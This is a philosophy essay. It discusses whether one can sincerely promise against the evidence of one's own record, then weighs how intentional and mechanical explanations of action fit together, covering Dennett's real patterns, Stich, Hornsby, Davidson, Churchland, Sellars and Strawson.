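In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran contrasts a deliberative stance toward oneself with a theoretical one. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop and then comes near a gaming table. The gambler may wonder whether his resolution is strong enough to hold him back. But his resolution is his own commitment not to gamble, so it can't hold him back unless he keeps to it. In Moran's view, a gambler who only looks for evidence of what he will do is avoiding a decision he has to make.

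Berislav Marušić applies a similar contrast to promises, first in an article and then in his book *Evidence and Agency* (2015). In *Marušić on the conditions for promising and deciding*, Gava quotes his statement of the problem. Suppose Clare promises to stop smoking. If she believes that she will stop, she seems to believe it against the evidence. If she doesn't believe it, her promise seems insincere. *The Promising Puzzle* points out that we can't easily avoid the problem by making fewer promises, because some of our most important ones, such as promises to stay faithful, raise the same problem.

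Marušić (2013) argues in *Promising against the Evidence* that Clare can rationally believe she will stop. When an action is up to us, he says, our reasons for doing it help determine whether it is rational to believe we will do it. He doesn't extend this to promises to do the impossible because, as he explains in the 3:AM interview *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, what is impossible isn't up to us.

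Vavova illustrates his view with two runners who each have a 30 per cent chance of running a marathon. One has kept only 30 per cent of her resolutions to exercise. The other is a superb athlete who keeps all of hers, but she needs a starting place from a lottery that 30 per cent of entrants win. A bookmaker could offer the same odds on both. But the first runner can affect the outcome by continuing to train, while the athlete can only wait for the draw.

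Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, add that a runner can make her plan conditional on some things but not others. She can decide that she will run if she gets a place, or unless she injures her ankle, because an injury would give her a reason not to run. But she can't sensibly decide that she will run unless she would rather stay in bed that morning, because merely wanting to stay in bed gives her no reason to abandon her decision.

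Marušić and Schwenkler also contrast deciding to run a marathon with predicting an election. Someone who predicts that a candidate will win is trying to match facts that don't depend on her reasoning. A runner who decides to run is trying to *make* her conclusion true, so she doesn't need the same kind of evidence for it. If the runner reasons only from odds, she may conclude that she will run but that there is a 20 per cent chance she won't, which they consider incoherent.

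They don't advise her to forget her past failures, and they think she should consider how difficult the marathon will be when she decides whether to enter and how to train. She may even reason that she is likely to want to skip the race, and watch *Chariots of Fire* the week before to prevent this. They also accept that a serious chance of failure stops her from *knowing* that she will run, just as someone who often makes mistakes may not know the answer to a long sum even when she does it correctly.

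Vavova objects that difficulty can't replace the chance of failure. If "difficult" means "likely to fail", Marušić has brought back the prediction he wanted to exclude. If it means "needing a lot of effort", it is a poor guide, since moving her heavy dresser would take her a lot of effort, but she is sure she could do it.

Vavova's best example is Professor Procrastinate, a character philosophers often use to discuss such choices. An editor invites him to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review on time, and terrible if he accepted and then put it off for too long, as he very probably would. Suppose he accepts but refuses to block the internet, because he wants to succeed by willpower alone, even though he knows this will be harder. His plan is bad because he will probably fail, and he has to predict his own behavior to see this. Marušić grants that people sometimes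 have to take an observer's view of themselves in such cases. Vavova replies that Marušić can't easily allow this, since he thinks that taking that view disrespects a person's agency.

Vavova seems right that Clare would be irrational to ignore her record. The runner who watches *Chariots of Fire* is already relying on a prediction, because wanting to stay in bed would hardly matter if it didn't make her more likely to stay there. The supposed incoherence disappears if "I will run" expresses an intention rather than a belief that she is certain to run. A smoker can say "I'm going to stop, though I may not manage it" and mean both parts. In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, Liberman argues that a promise expresses a resolution. If so, Clare can promise sincerely as long as she has resolved to stop, even if she isn't sure she will succeed.

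But Marušić is right that she can't leave the decision to her record. If she thinks, "I'll start again anyway, so I may as well have one now," she is treating her relapse as fixed, although it depends partly on whether she has this cigarette. Her record is good evidence of what happens when she relies on willpower and keeps a packet in the house, but weaker evidence of what would happen if she used patches and gave the packet away. So she can use predictions to compare ways of stopping, but she still has to choose one.

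Clare's daughter has to decide whether to believe the promise. Marušić thinks people can rationally trust someone against the evidence if that person is trustworthy, which he distinguishes from being reliable. Vavova considers someone whose unfaithful partner promises not to cheat again. She doesn't see how this person could judge the partner's trustworthiness except by looking at the partner's character and past conduct, which are also the evidence of reliability. Similarly, Clare's daughter has good reason to ask what will be different this time.

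Clare might promise only to try. Marušić's reply, as *Promising to Try* (2015) describes it, is that if trying means resisting temptation, Clare is again promising against the evidence, and if it doesn't, she isn't committing herself to enough. But she could also promise particular things she is likely to do, such as seeing her doctor on Monday and telling her daughter if she smokes.

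## Can the two stances be joined in one account of a person?

At a residents' meeting, the chair asks everyone in favour of a new playground to raise a hand, and Maya raises hers. Her neighbour would say that she wants the playground and believes that a raised hand counts as a vote for it. A neurologist would say that signals travelled from her brain down her spinal cord and along the nerves to her shoulder, where they made the muscles contract.

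Philosophers have proposed several ways of joining intentional and mechanical explanations, but they don't all mean the same thing by "joining." Two explanations are *consistent* if both can be true of the same act. One is *derivable* from the other if someone could work it out knowing only the other. They are *usable together* if someone can rely on both in a single piece of reasoning. For example, a cook can use a recipe together with a chemist's analysis of her flour, although she couldn't derive either from the other.

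Malcolm failed to show that the explanations are inconsistent. But Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion still requires some account of how Maya's wish is related to her nerve signals, and the proposals differ most in the account they give.

### What would a perfect physicist miss?

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict human behaviour particle by particle, days in advance. He takes the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected that if the Martians can predict us without mentioning beliefs, perhaps we have beliefs only from the viewpoint of observers who are worse at physics.

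Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Suppose a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been about the same. Maya, too, could have raised her left arm, called out "aye", or nodded at the chair, and the chair would still have added one to the count. These movements have little in common physically, so a Martian who thinks only about particles has no reason to group them.

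Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says, "You're coming home early?", learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a great deal, including how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision, so the human's success without these calculations looks like magic to him.

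When Dennett gave this argument in Oxford, someone in the audience objected that the Martian's physics would also cover the human's brain, so the Martian would have predicted the human's prediction too. Dennett accepts this but replies that the Martian still couldn't understand how somebody with so little information had got the answer right.

The Martian could also work out what would have happened if Maya had raised her other arm. He could repeat the calculation for thousands of movements and find that the chair's pencil makes the same mark after each. So the story shows that physics leaves out a way of classifying movements that lets someone predict a great deal from very little, but not that it leaves out any event or cause. This is enough to answer Nozick, because the classification's success is a fact about Maya and the chair, and would remain one even if every observer were brilliant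 at physics.

### Dots, gliders and beliefs

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to define exactly when a pattern is real. He prints ten rows of ninety dots, each alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, so that the picture shows five black bars. Sending this picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a description such as "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white" takes far fewer. If a few dots are the wrong colour, the sender can list them as exceptions and still use fewer than 900 bits. As the exceptions multiply, the description grows until it is no shorter than the list of dots.

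The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The description needn't be exact to be useful. No one could rebuild a picture from the description "five black bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong", but a gambler who used it to bet on the colour of the next dot would make money.

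Dennett extends the idea with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It consists of a grid of squares, each either on or off, and each with eight neighbours. If exactly three of a square's neighbours are on, it will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it will stay as it is. Otherwise it will be off. These are the only laws, so anyone who knows which squares are on now can predict every later state of the grid without error.

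A shape of five squares called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, and another shape, called an eater, can destroy it. The squares themselves only switch on and off in place. Someone who follows the glider can predict what happens much faster than someone who checks every square, but the prediction may be wrong if stray squares hit the glider and break it. Mathematicians have proved that players could build a general-purpose computer out of such shapes. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-copying machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion squares. On a screen with squares a millimetre wide, it would be three kilometres across.

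Suppose this computer is playing chess. An observer who realises this can work out white's best move in her head, while one who knows only about squares would have to calculate trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict what happens next. Dennett thinks the intentional stance saves as much work with people. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if somebody throws a brick at him, but nobody will ever do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

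On this view, Maya's wish for a playground is real in roughly the way a centre of gravity is. Engineers take a centre of gravity seriously because it helps them describe real forces, even though it isn't a small object inside a thing. Dennett contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

Some readers of a draft took him to mean that beliefs have no effects. He replies with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by will understand it, whereas changing the colour of the lettering will make less difference. To find out why the sign draws people, one has to vary what they believe when they see it. Similarly, if the chair had asked for votes against the playground in the same tone of voice, Maya would have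 kept her arm down.

Dennett therefore keeps both the wish and its influence on what Maya does. He gives up the ideas that the wish must be a particular item in her head and that there is always a definite answer about what she wants. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she will do, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she kills herself, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. If both men predict her behavior equally well over many years, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

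This is plausible for vague, long-standing attitudes, but harder to accept for one momentous decision. Dennett admits that a close look at Ella's last seconds would favour Brown, but says that anyone who looks that closely has moved to the design or physical stance. Yet Ella might have told a friend that morning what she meant to do, and a friend who listens to her is still taking the intentional stance. Jones could call her words noise as well, but Dennett accepts that an interpretation fails if its defender has to keep inventing far-fetched excuses.

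### Thermostats, leopards and voters

A real pattern isn't always a pattern of belief, because plenty of things without beliefs, such as wallpaper, can also be described efficiently. In *True Believers*, Dennett counts something as a believer only if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. This excludes the lectern he was speaking at. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts only that it will stay put, which everyone already knew.

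The thermostat is harder to exclude. For the sake of argument, Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler. But nothing inside it connects these beliefs with heat. If someone attached the same mechanism to a water tank, it would control the water level.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if told it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without being rebuilt, and makes it more natural to say that its states are about the heat in this particular room. Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" at which it becomes a believer, and that the same process, continued much further, leads to us.

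Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, proposes a stricter rule, that we should explain an animal's behavior by what it wants and believes only when no single mechanical rule covers that behavior. Suppose an animal flees whenever it smells a leopard. We might say that it wants to escape and believes a leopard is near. But if one chemical always sets off the same sequence of muscle movements, a rule connecting the two covers every case, and Bennett prefers that rule because it is more basic. To test which explanation fits, researchers should give the animal other signs of leopards, such as a paw print, and put it in situations where it needs a different way to escape. If it still escapes, and no single rule about smells and muscles covers what it does, they may explain its behavior by what it wants and believes.

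Maya passes this test because she keeps her hand down when the motion is about a car park, and she would vote for the playground by letter if the residents' association asked for letters. A man who raised his arm whenever he heard "all those in favour", even on the radio, would fail it, because one rule linking a sound to a movement would cover everything he did.

Even if neuroscientists found a single brain state that was present whenever Maya voted for a playground, they would still have to mention playgrounds and votes to explain what the state's causes or effects had in common. The state would have many different causes, such as a speech or a leaflet, and would produce many different movements, such as lifting an arm or signing a form. The discovery would therefore not make her wish redundant under Bennett's rule, though it might seem to.

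Bennett thinks his condition would save Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". He also advises Dennett to stop talking about stances, because the word makes Dennett seem less of a realist than he is. The condition improves Dennett's account, though it doesn't give a sharp boundary. Bennett accepts that things can satisfy it to different degrees, but he says some things don't satisfy it at all.

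Millhouse (2021) also finds it unclear how much realism Dennett is committed to, and proposes a different restriction. On this proposal, a physical system really has a pattern only if a short computer program could interpret the system as having it. Somebody with a long enough codebook could translate the vibrations of a brick into the moves of a chess game, but all the information about the game would come from the codebook.

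### Muddles and puppets

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) argues against the assumption that believers are rational. Suppose the motion is "that this meeting does not oppose the playground", and Maya votes against it by mistake because she loses track of the negatives. Her neighbours would say that she got muddled. But an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so such an agent can't get muddled. Stich concludes that if we adopted Dennett's notion of belief, we could no longer describe what went wrong.

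In Stich's example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes straight away that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Dennett says that people question someone's rationality last, but Stich thinks this is true only of mistakes that we can't imagine making ourselves. The findings on puzzling actions are compatible with this, since watering a garden in the rain isn't a familiar mistake.

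Stich thinks Dennett wavers between two answers. One is that people come close to the ideal because evolution favours true beliefs. Stich replies that evolution can favour useful mistakes. An animal that avoids every berry resembling the one that made it ill will have many false beliefs about berries, but it may outlive an animal that keeps trying them.

Dennett's other answer is to start from perfect rationality and subtract whatever a particular person gets wrong. He was once reluctant to do this, and compared a theory that allowed people a fixed quota of errors to a chess rule allowing a certain number of illegal moves. But in *True Believers* he writes that one starts with the ideal and "revises downward as circumstances dictate".

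Stich would rather explain belief without appealing to an ideal believer. On his view, when we say that Maya believes something, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say it ourselves. This explains why we find familiar confusions easier to describe than bizarre ones. He also doubts that anyone knows what an ideal believer would believe, such as whether a frog should believe that there is a fly in front of it or merely that there is food.

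Stich's proposal better explains Maya's muddle, but it works less well for people who reason better than we do. A weak chess player who expects a strong opponent to find the best move isn't asking what he would do in her place. Since Stich also says that we take ourselves to be roughly rational, the two standards will usually lead to the same conclusion about people like us.

Stich also complains that Dennett treats beliefs as mere aids to calculation. Suppose Maya turned out to be an organic puppet that Martians had been moving by remote control. In a reply that Stich quotes, Dennett agreed that such a discovery could upset what we think about believers and moral agents. Stich asks why it should, since the puppet would be as easy to predict as before and so would still have beliefs by Dennett's definition.

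Dennett could answer that the neighbours had found a real pattern but attributed it to the wrong creature. If somebody told the Martians that the vote was cancelled but didn't tell the puppet, her arm would stay down, so the beliefs that explain her movements would be the Martians'. This answer seems right, but it requires Dennett to ask what produces the behaviour as well as how well the stance predicts it. That is part of what Stich wanted.

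### Explaining Maya and explaining her nerves

Jennifer Hornsby thinks that Dennett had a better view in his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969). There he separated the explanation of people, their sensations and their activities from the "sub-personal" explanation of brains and nervous systems. On Hornsby's reading of this distinction in *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000), once we have said that Maya raised her arm to vote for a playground she wants, we have finished explaining why she did it. If someone asks how she moves her arm when she wants to, the answer is "She just can". Brain scientists answer a different question, about what in her nerves and muscles enables her to move it.

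Hornsby contrasts this with how physicists explain a gas. The gas laws connect its pressure, volume and temperature, and physicists can also explain these facts through the motion of its molecules. She denies that anyone could give a second explanation of this kind for Maya's vote, because an account of what happens inside Maya doesn't mention anyone who could have a reason to vote.

She also poses a dilemma for anyone who identifies Maya's trying to raise her arm with an event in her brain. If part of the brain moves the arm directly, it does so at a distance, like someone bending a spoon by willpower. If it moves the arm indirectly, it would have to know how, as Maya knows which switch turns on the kitchen light. But parts of brains know nothing. The dilemma shows that part of a brain can't *act* as Maya does. However, an event in the brain can cause her arm to rise without knowing anything,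 just as a spark can set fire to petrol.

By the late 1970s, Dennett was explaining a person as an organisation of simpler subsystems, and taking the intentional stance toward those subsystems too. Hornsby objects that if people and parts of brains have beliefs only in the sense that it is useful to treat them as believers, personal explanation has nothing special left to explain. She would say that Maya really believes things, while scientists may talk *as if* part of her brain did. In *True Believers*, Dennett insists that the difference between Maya and a thermostat is one of degree, though an enormous one.

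Hornsby keeps reasons as full explanations and gives up hope that brain science will explain them further. This prevents brain science from displacing reasons, but the separation between the two is hard to maintain. Hornsby can say that a seizure leaves no action to explain. Depression is a harder case because it can change what someone sees as a reason without stopping them from acting on reasons.

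Sedivy (1995), reviewing Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*, also defends the early distinction. Sedivy accepts that people are entirely physical, but argues that the same thing may need more than one kind of explanation. On this view, the hard part is to "leave explanations unaligned" and stop wanting to connect them. A philosopher may be able to do that, but a psychiatrist choosing between drugs and conversation for Nadia needs to know how the illness affects her reasons.

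Donald Davidson connects the two explanations more closely, but without making either derivable from the other. His argument, in "Mental Events" (1970), has three premises:

1. Some mental events cause physical ones, as when Maya's decision makes her arm rise.
2. Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events, under some description of them.
3. No strict law connects events described in mental terms with events described in physical terms.

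The law that covers Maya's decision and the rising of her arm must therefore apply to the decision under a physical description. Because the decision has a physical description, it is a physical event.

Davidson defends the third premise by appealing to how we attribute beliefs and wishes. If Maya votes for the playground and then says that she can't stand children, her neighbours will reconsider everything they thought she wanted, and may decide that she voted to please her sister. They are trying to find an outlook that is reasonable and consistent as a whole, and physicists have no such aim in describing her nerves. Davidson still holds that decisions have physical effects and that physics is complete, but he denies that there are precise laws of the mind.

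Critics object that on this account the decision moves Maya's arm only because of its physical features. If someone uses a bundle of love letters to hold down some bills, the letters work because of their weight, and what is written in them makes no difference. Davidson replied that events are causes however we describe them, and that nothing mental can differ without some physical difference. But different words in the letters would also have required different ink marks, and the bills would still have stayed in place.

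Dennett's example of the restaurant sign offers a better reply. Changing what the sign means changes the size of the crowd, but changing what the letters mean doesn't change the bills. Maya's decision is like the sign, because if she had decided against the playground, she wouldn't have raised her arm. Davidson can accept this, since a rough generalisation about what people do when they want playgrounds doesn't have to be a strict law.

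Davidson also disagrees with Dennett about rival interpretations. According to Dennett, Davidson compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the differences between interpretations seem too harmless. The choice of scale doesn't affect a prediction about whether a pond will freeze, but Brown and Jones disagreed about whether Ella would die.

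### Could anyone work out the beliefs from the physics?

Beliefs would be easiest to derive from the brain if they were like sentences written in it, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor held. A scientist who had learned the code could read Maya's opinion of the playground from her neurons. In 1981, Dennett expected that some loose version of this theory would prove correct, mainly because nobody could think of another way for a finite brain to learn and represent so much. By 1991, he was calling Fodor's view much stronger than the evidence supported. He suggests that people may seem to have neat, separate beliefs partly because they have to state them in separate words.

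McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, argue for a more modest derivation. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who understands physics but has no notion of a mind. In a test for children, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and goes away, and a doll called Anne then moves it to another box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble. Young children often point to where the marble is now. The ultra-scientist couldn't give even that wrong answer, because she doesn't understand what it means to look for something.

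The ultra-scientist then studies a small blob. In each trial, a ball rolls down a slope and drops out of one of two chutes within five seconds. More than nine times out of ten, the blob is under that chute by the end of the five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed. She wants to know where the blob will be after three seconds. It must be close enough to reach the chute in the remaining two seconds, so she can infer that it will already be on that side of the line between the chutes. She has predicted its movement from where it will end up, without knowing how it works inside. McGregor and Chrisley think this already resembles an explanation by goals.

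To reach something like belief, they consider what information can affect the blob. The ultra-scientist may have to ask which movement would lead to the usual outcome in a situation other than the real one. That situation then plays the role of a belief, and the outcome plays the role of a goal. We reason the same way when we explain why Maya voted against the playground she wanted. Her vote would have helped her get it if the motion had meant what she thought.

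If this argument works, someone who thinks only about physics has good reason to adopt a method very like the intentional stance. But to derive it, she needs many observations of how the blob behaves as well as the laws of physics. The method also only predicts behavior, so Hornsby could still say that the blob merely behaves as if it wanted something.

### Should neuroscience replace beliefs?

Paul Churchland thinks intentional explanations aren't worth deriving from mechanical ones. In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), he argues that folk psychology is a theory and probably false. He says it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness, has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks, and doesn't fit with the rest of science. He expects neuroscience to replace beliefs and desires, much as chemistry replaced alchemy. Scientists would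 then explain why Maya's arm went up without saying that she wanted anything. Churchland keeps the mechanical explanation and gives up the intentional one, so he doesn't reconcile the two stances in any of the three senses.

Some philosophers object that Churchland's position is self-defeating because he asks us to believe that there are no beliefs. This objection resembles Malcolm's paradox about the neurologist and has a similar weakness. Churchland compares the objection to arguing that anyone who denies that living things contain a "vital spirit" must be dead, and so can't be saying anything. Both arguments assume the theory in dispute.

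Dennett has a better objection. He points out that Churchland himself admires how well folk psychology predicts behaviour. Neuroscientists will no doubt be able to explain many of its errors by going into enough detail, but their description may be nearly as long as a list of every neuron. People won't give up a quick method that is usually right for one that takes a lifetime to apply. Churchland can reply that a better theory might also be simple, and Dennett accepts this possibility. But the old pattern would still be there, just as the picture still has five black bars if someone finds a more accurate description of the dots.

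On Stich's account, beliefs are states that help to produce behaviour, so if the brain turned out not to have the kind of organisation we assume, there would be no beliefs. Dennett's looser account makes beliefs much less vulnerable to findings in neuroscience. Hornsby's account also protects them, because she does not expect to find beliefs in the brain.

### One view or two?

In "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962), Wilfrid Sellars sought to unite the two explanations. His "manifest image" is the world as people ordinarily understand it, including persons, colours and intentions. The "scientific image" is the world as theories about unobservable things describe it. Each is meant to be a complete picture, so a philosopher can't simply place them side by side. Sellars hoped to combine them as our eyes combine two flat images into a single view with depth.

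For Sellars, science is the final authority on what exists. But he thinks that calling Maya a person both describes her and places her in a community whose members share intentions, such as the intention to accept the result of the vote. He therefore thinks we can add these shared intentions to the scientific picture without translating talk about persons into science. We can then think of the organism that science describes as someone with rights and duties.

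One difficulty is that the residents' intentions seem to be facts about the residents, so a complete scientific image should already include them. Sellars can answer that someone who says "we shall accept the result" is committing herself, whereas someone who says that the residents usually accept results is only reporting what they do. This is a good answer about Maya's right to vote, but not about her wish for a playground, which her neighbour mentions to explain and predict what she does. Sellars expected science to identify thoughts with brain processes, so his fusion depends partly on a scientific result he didn't have.

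Dennett borrows the term "manifest image" but gives the image a practical origin in evolution and culture. He cites an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A bird that catches insects one at a time has to track each of them, whereas an anteater can treat ants as a kind of stuff that covers the ground, and neither animal is mistaken.

P. F. Strawson takes a similarly tolerant view in *Skepticism and Naturalism* (1985). He argues that it is right to see Maya as deserving praise or blame for what she does when we take the participant attitude, and right to see her action as simply another natural event when we take the objective attitude. The two views seem to conflict only if we suppose that there is a further standpoint from which to judge which is correct, and Strawson thinks there isn't one. He accepts each view as valid relative to its own standpoint and gives up on finding a single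 view that includes both.

But people sometimes have to make a single decision. Suppose Maya votes twice, and the committee must decide whether to ban her from the next meeting. It doesn't help the committee to learn that from one standpoint she deserves a ban and from the other nobody deserves anything. Strawson could reply that anyone who asks what Maya deserves has already taken the participant attitude, and should find out whether she knew what she was doing. Medical evidence may help answer that question. If so, what we learn from one standpoint can change what we ought to think from the other, so the two are less independent than his argument suggests.

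The proposals give different answers about the three kinds of reconciliation.

| Proposal | Consistent? | Derivable? | Usable together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes | Only by someone who notices the pattern | Yes, as the purpose requires |
| Hornsby | Yes | No | Yes, for different questions |
| Davidson | Yes | No, for lack of strict laws | Yes, about the same event |
| McGregor and Chrisley | Yes | In part, from observed behaviour | Yes |
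| Sellars | Yes, once fused | Thoughts perhaps, but not rights and duties | Yes, in a single view |
| Strawson | Yes, each from its own standpoint | No | By turns |
| Churchland | No | No | Only until neuroscience improves |

People often need to use both stances together in ordinary situations. Suppose Maya has injured her shoulder and can lift her arm only halfway. A visitor who sees her lift it during a vote might think she is unsure how to vote or is reaching for her collar. The chair knows about the injury and has heard her campaign for the playground all year. He works out that if she wants to vote, she will raise her hand only to about the height of her ear, so he counts her.
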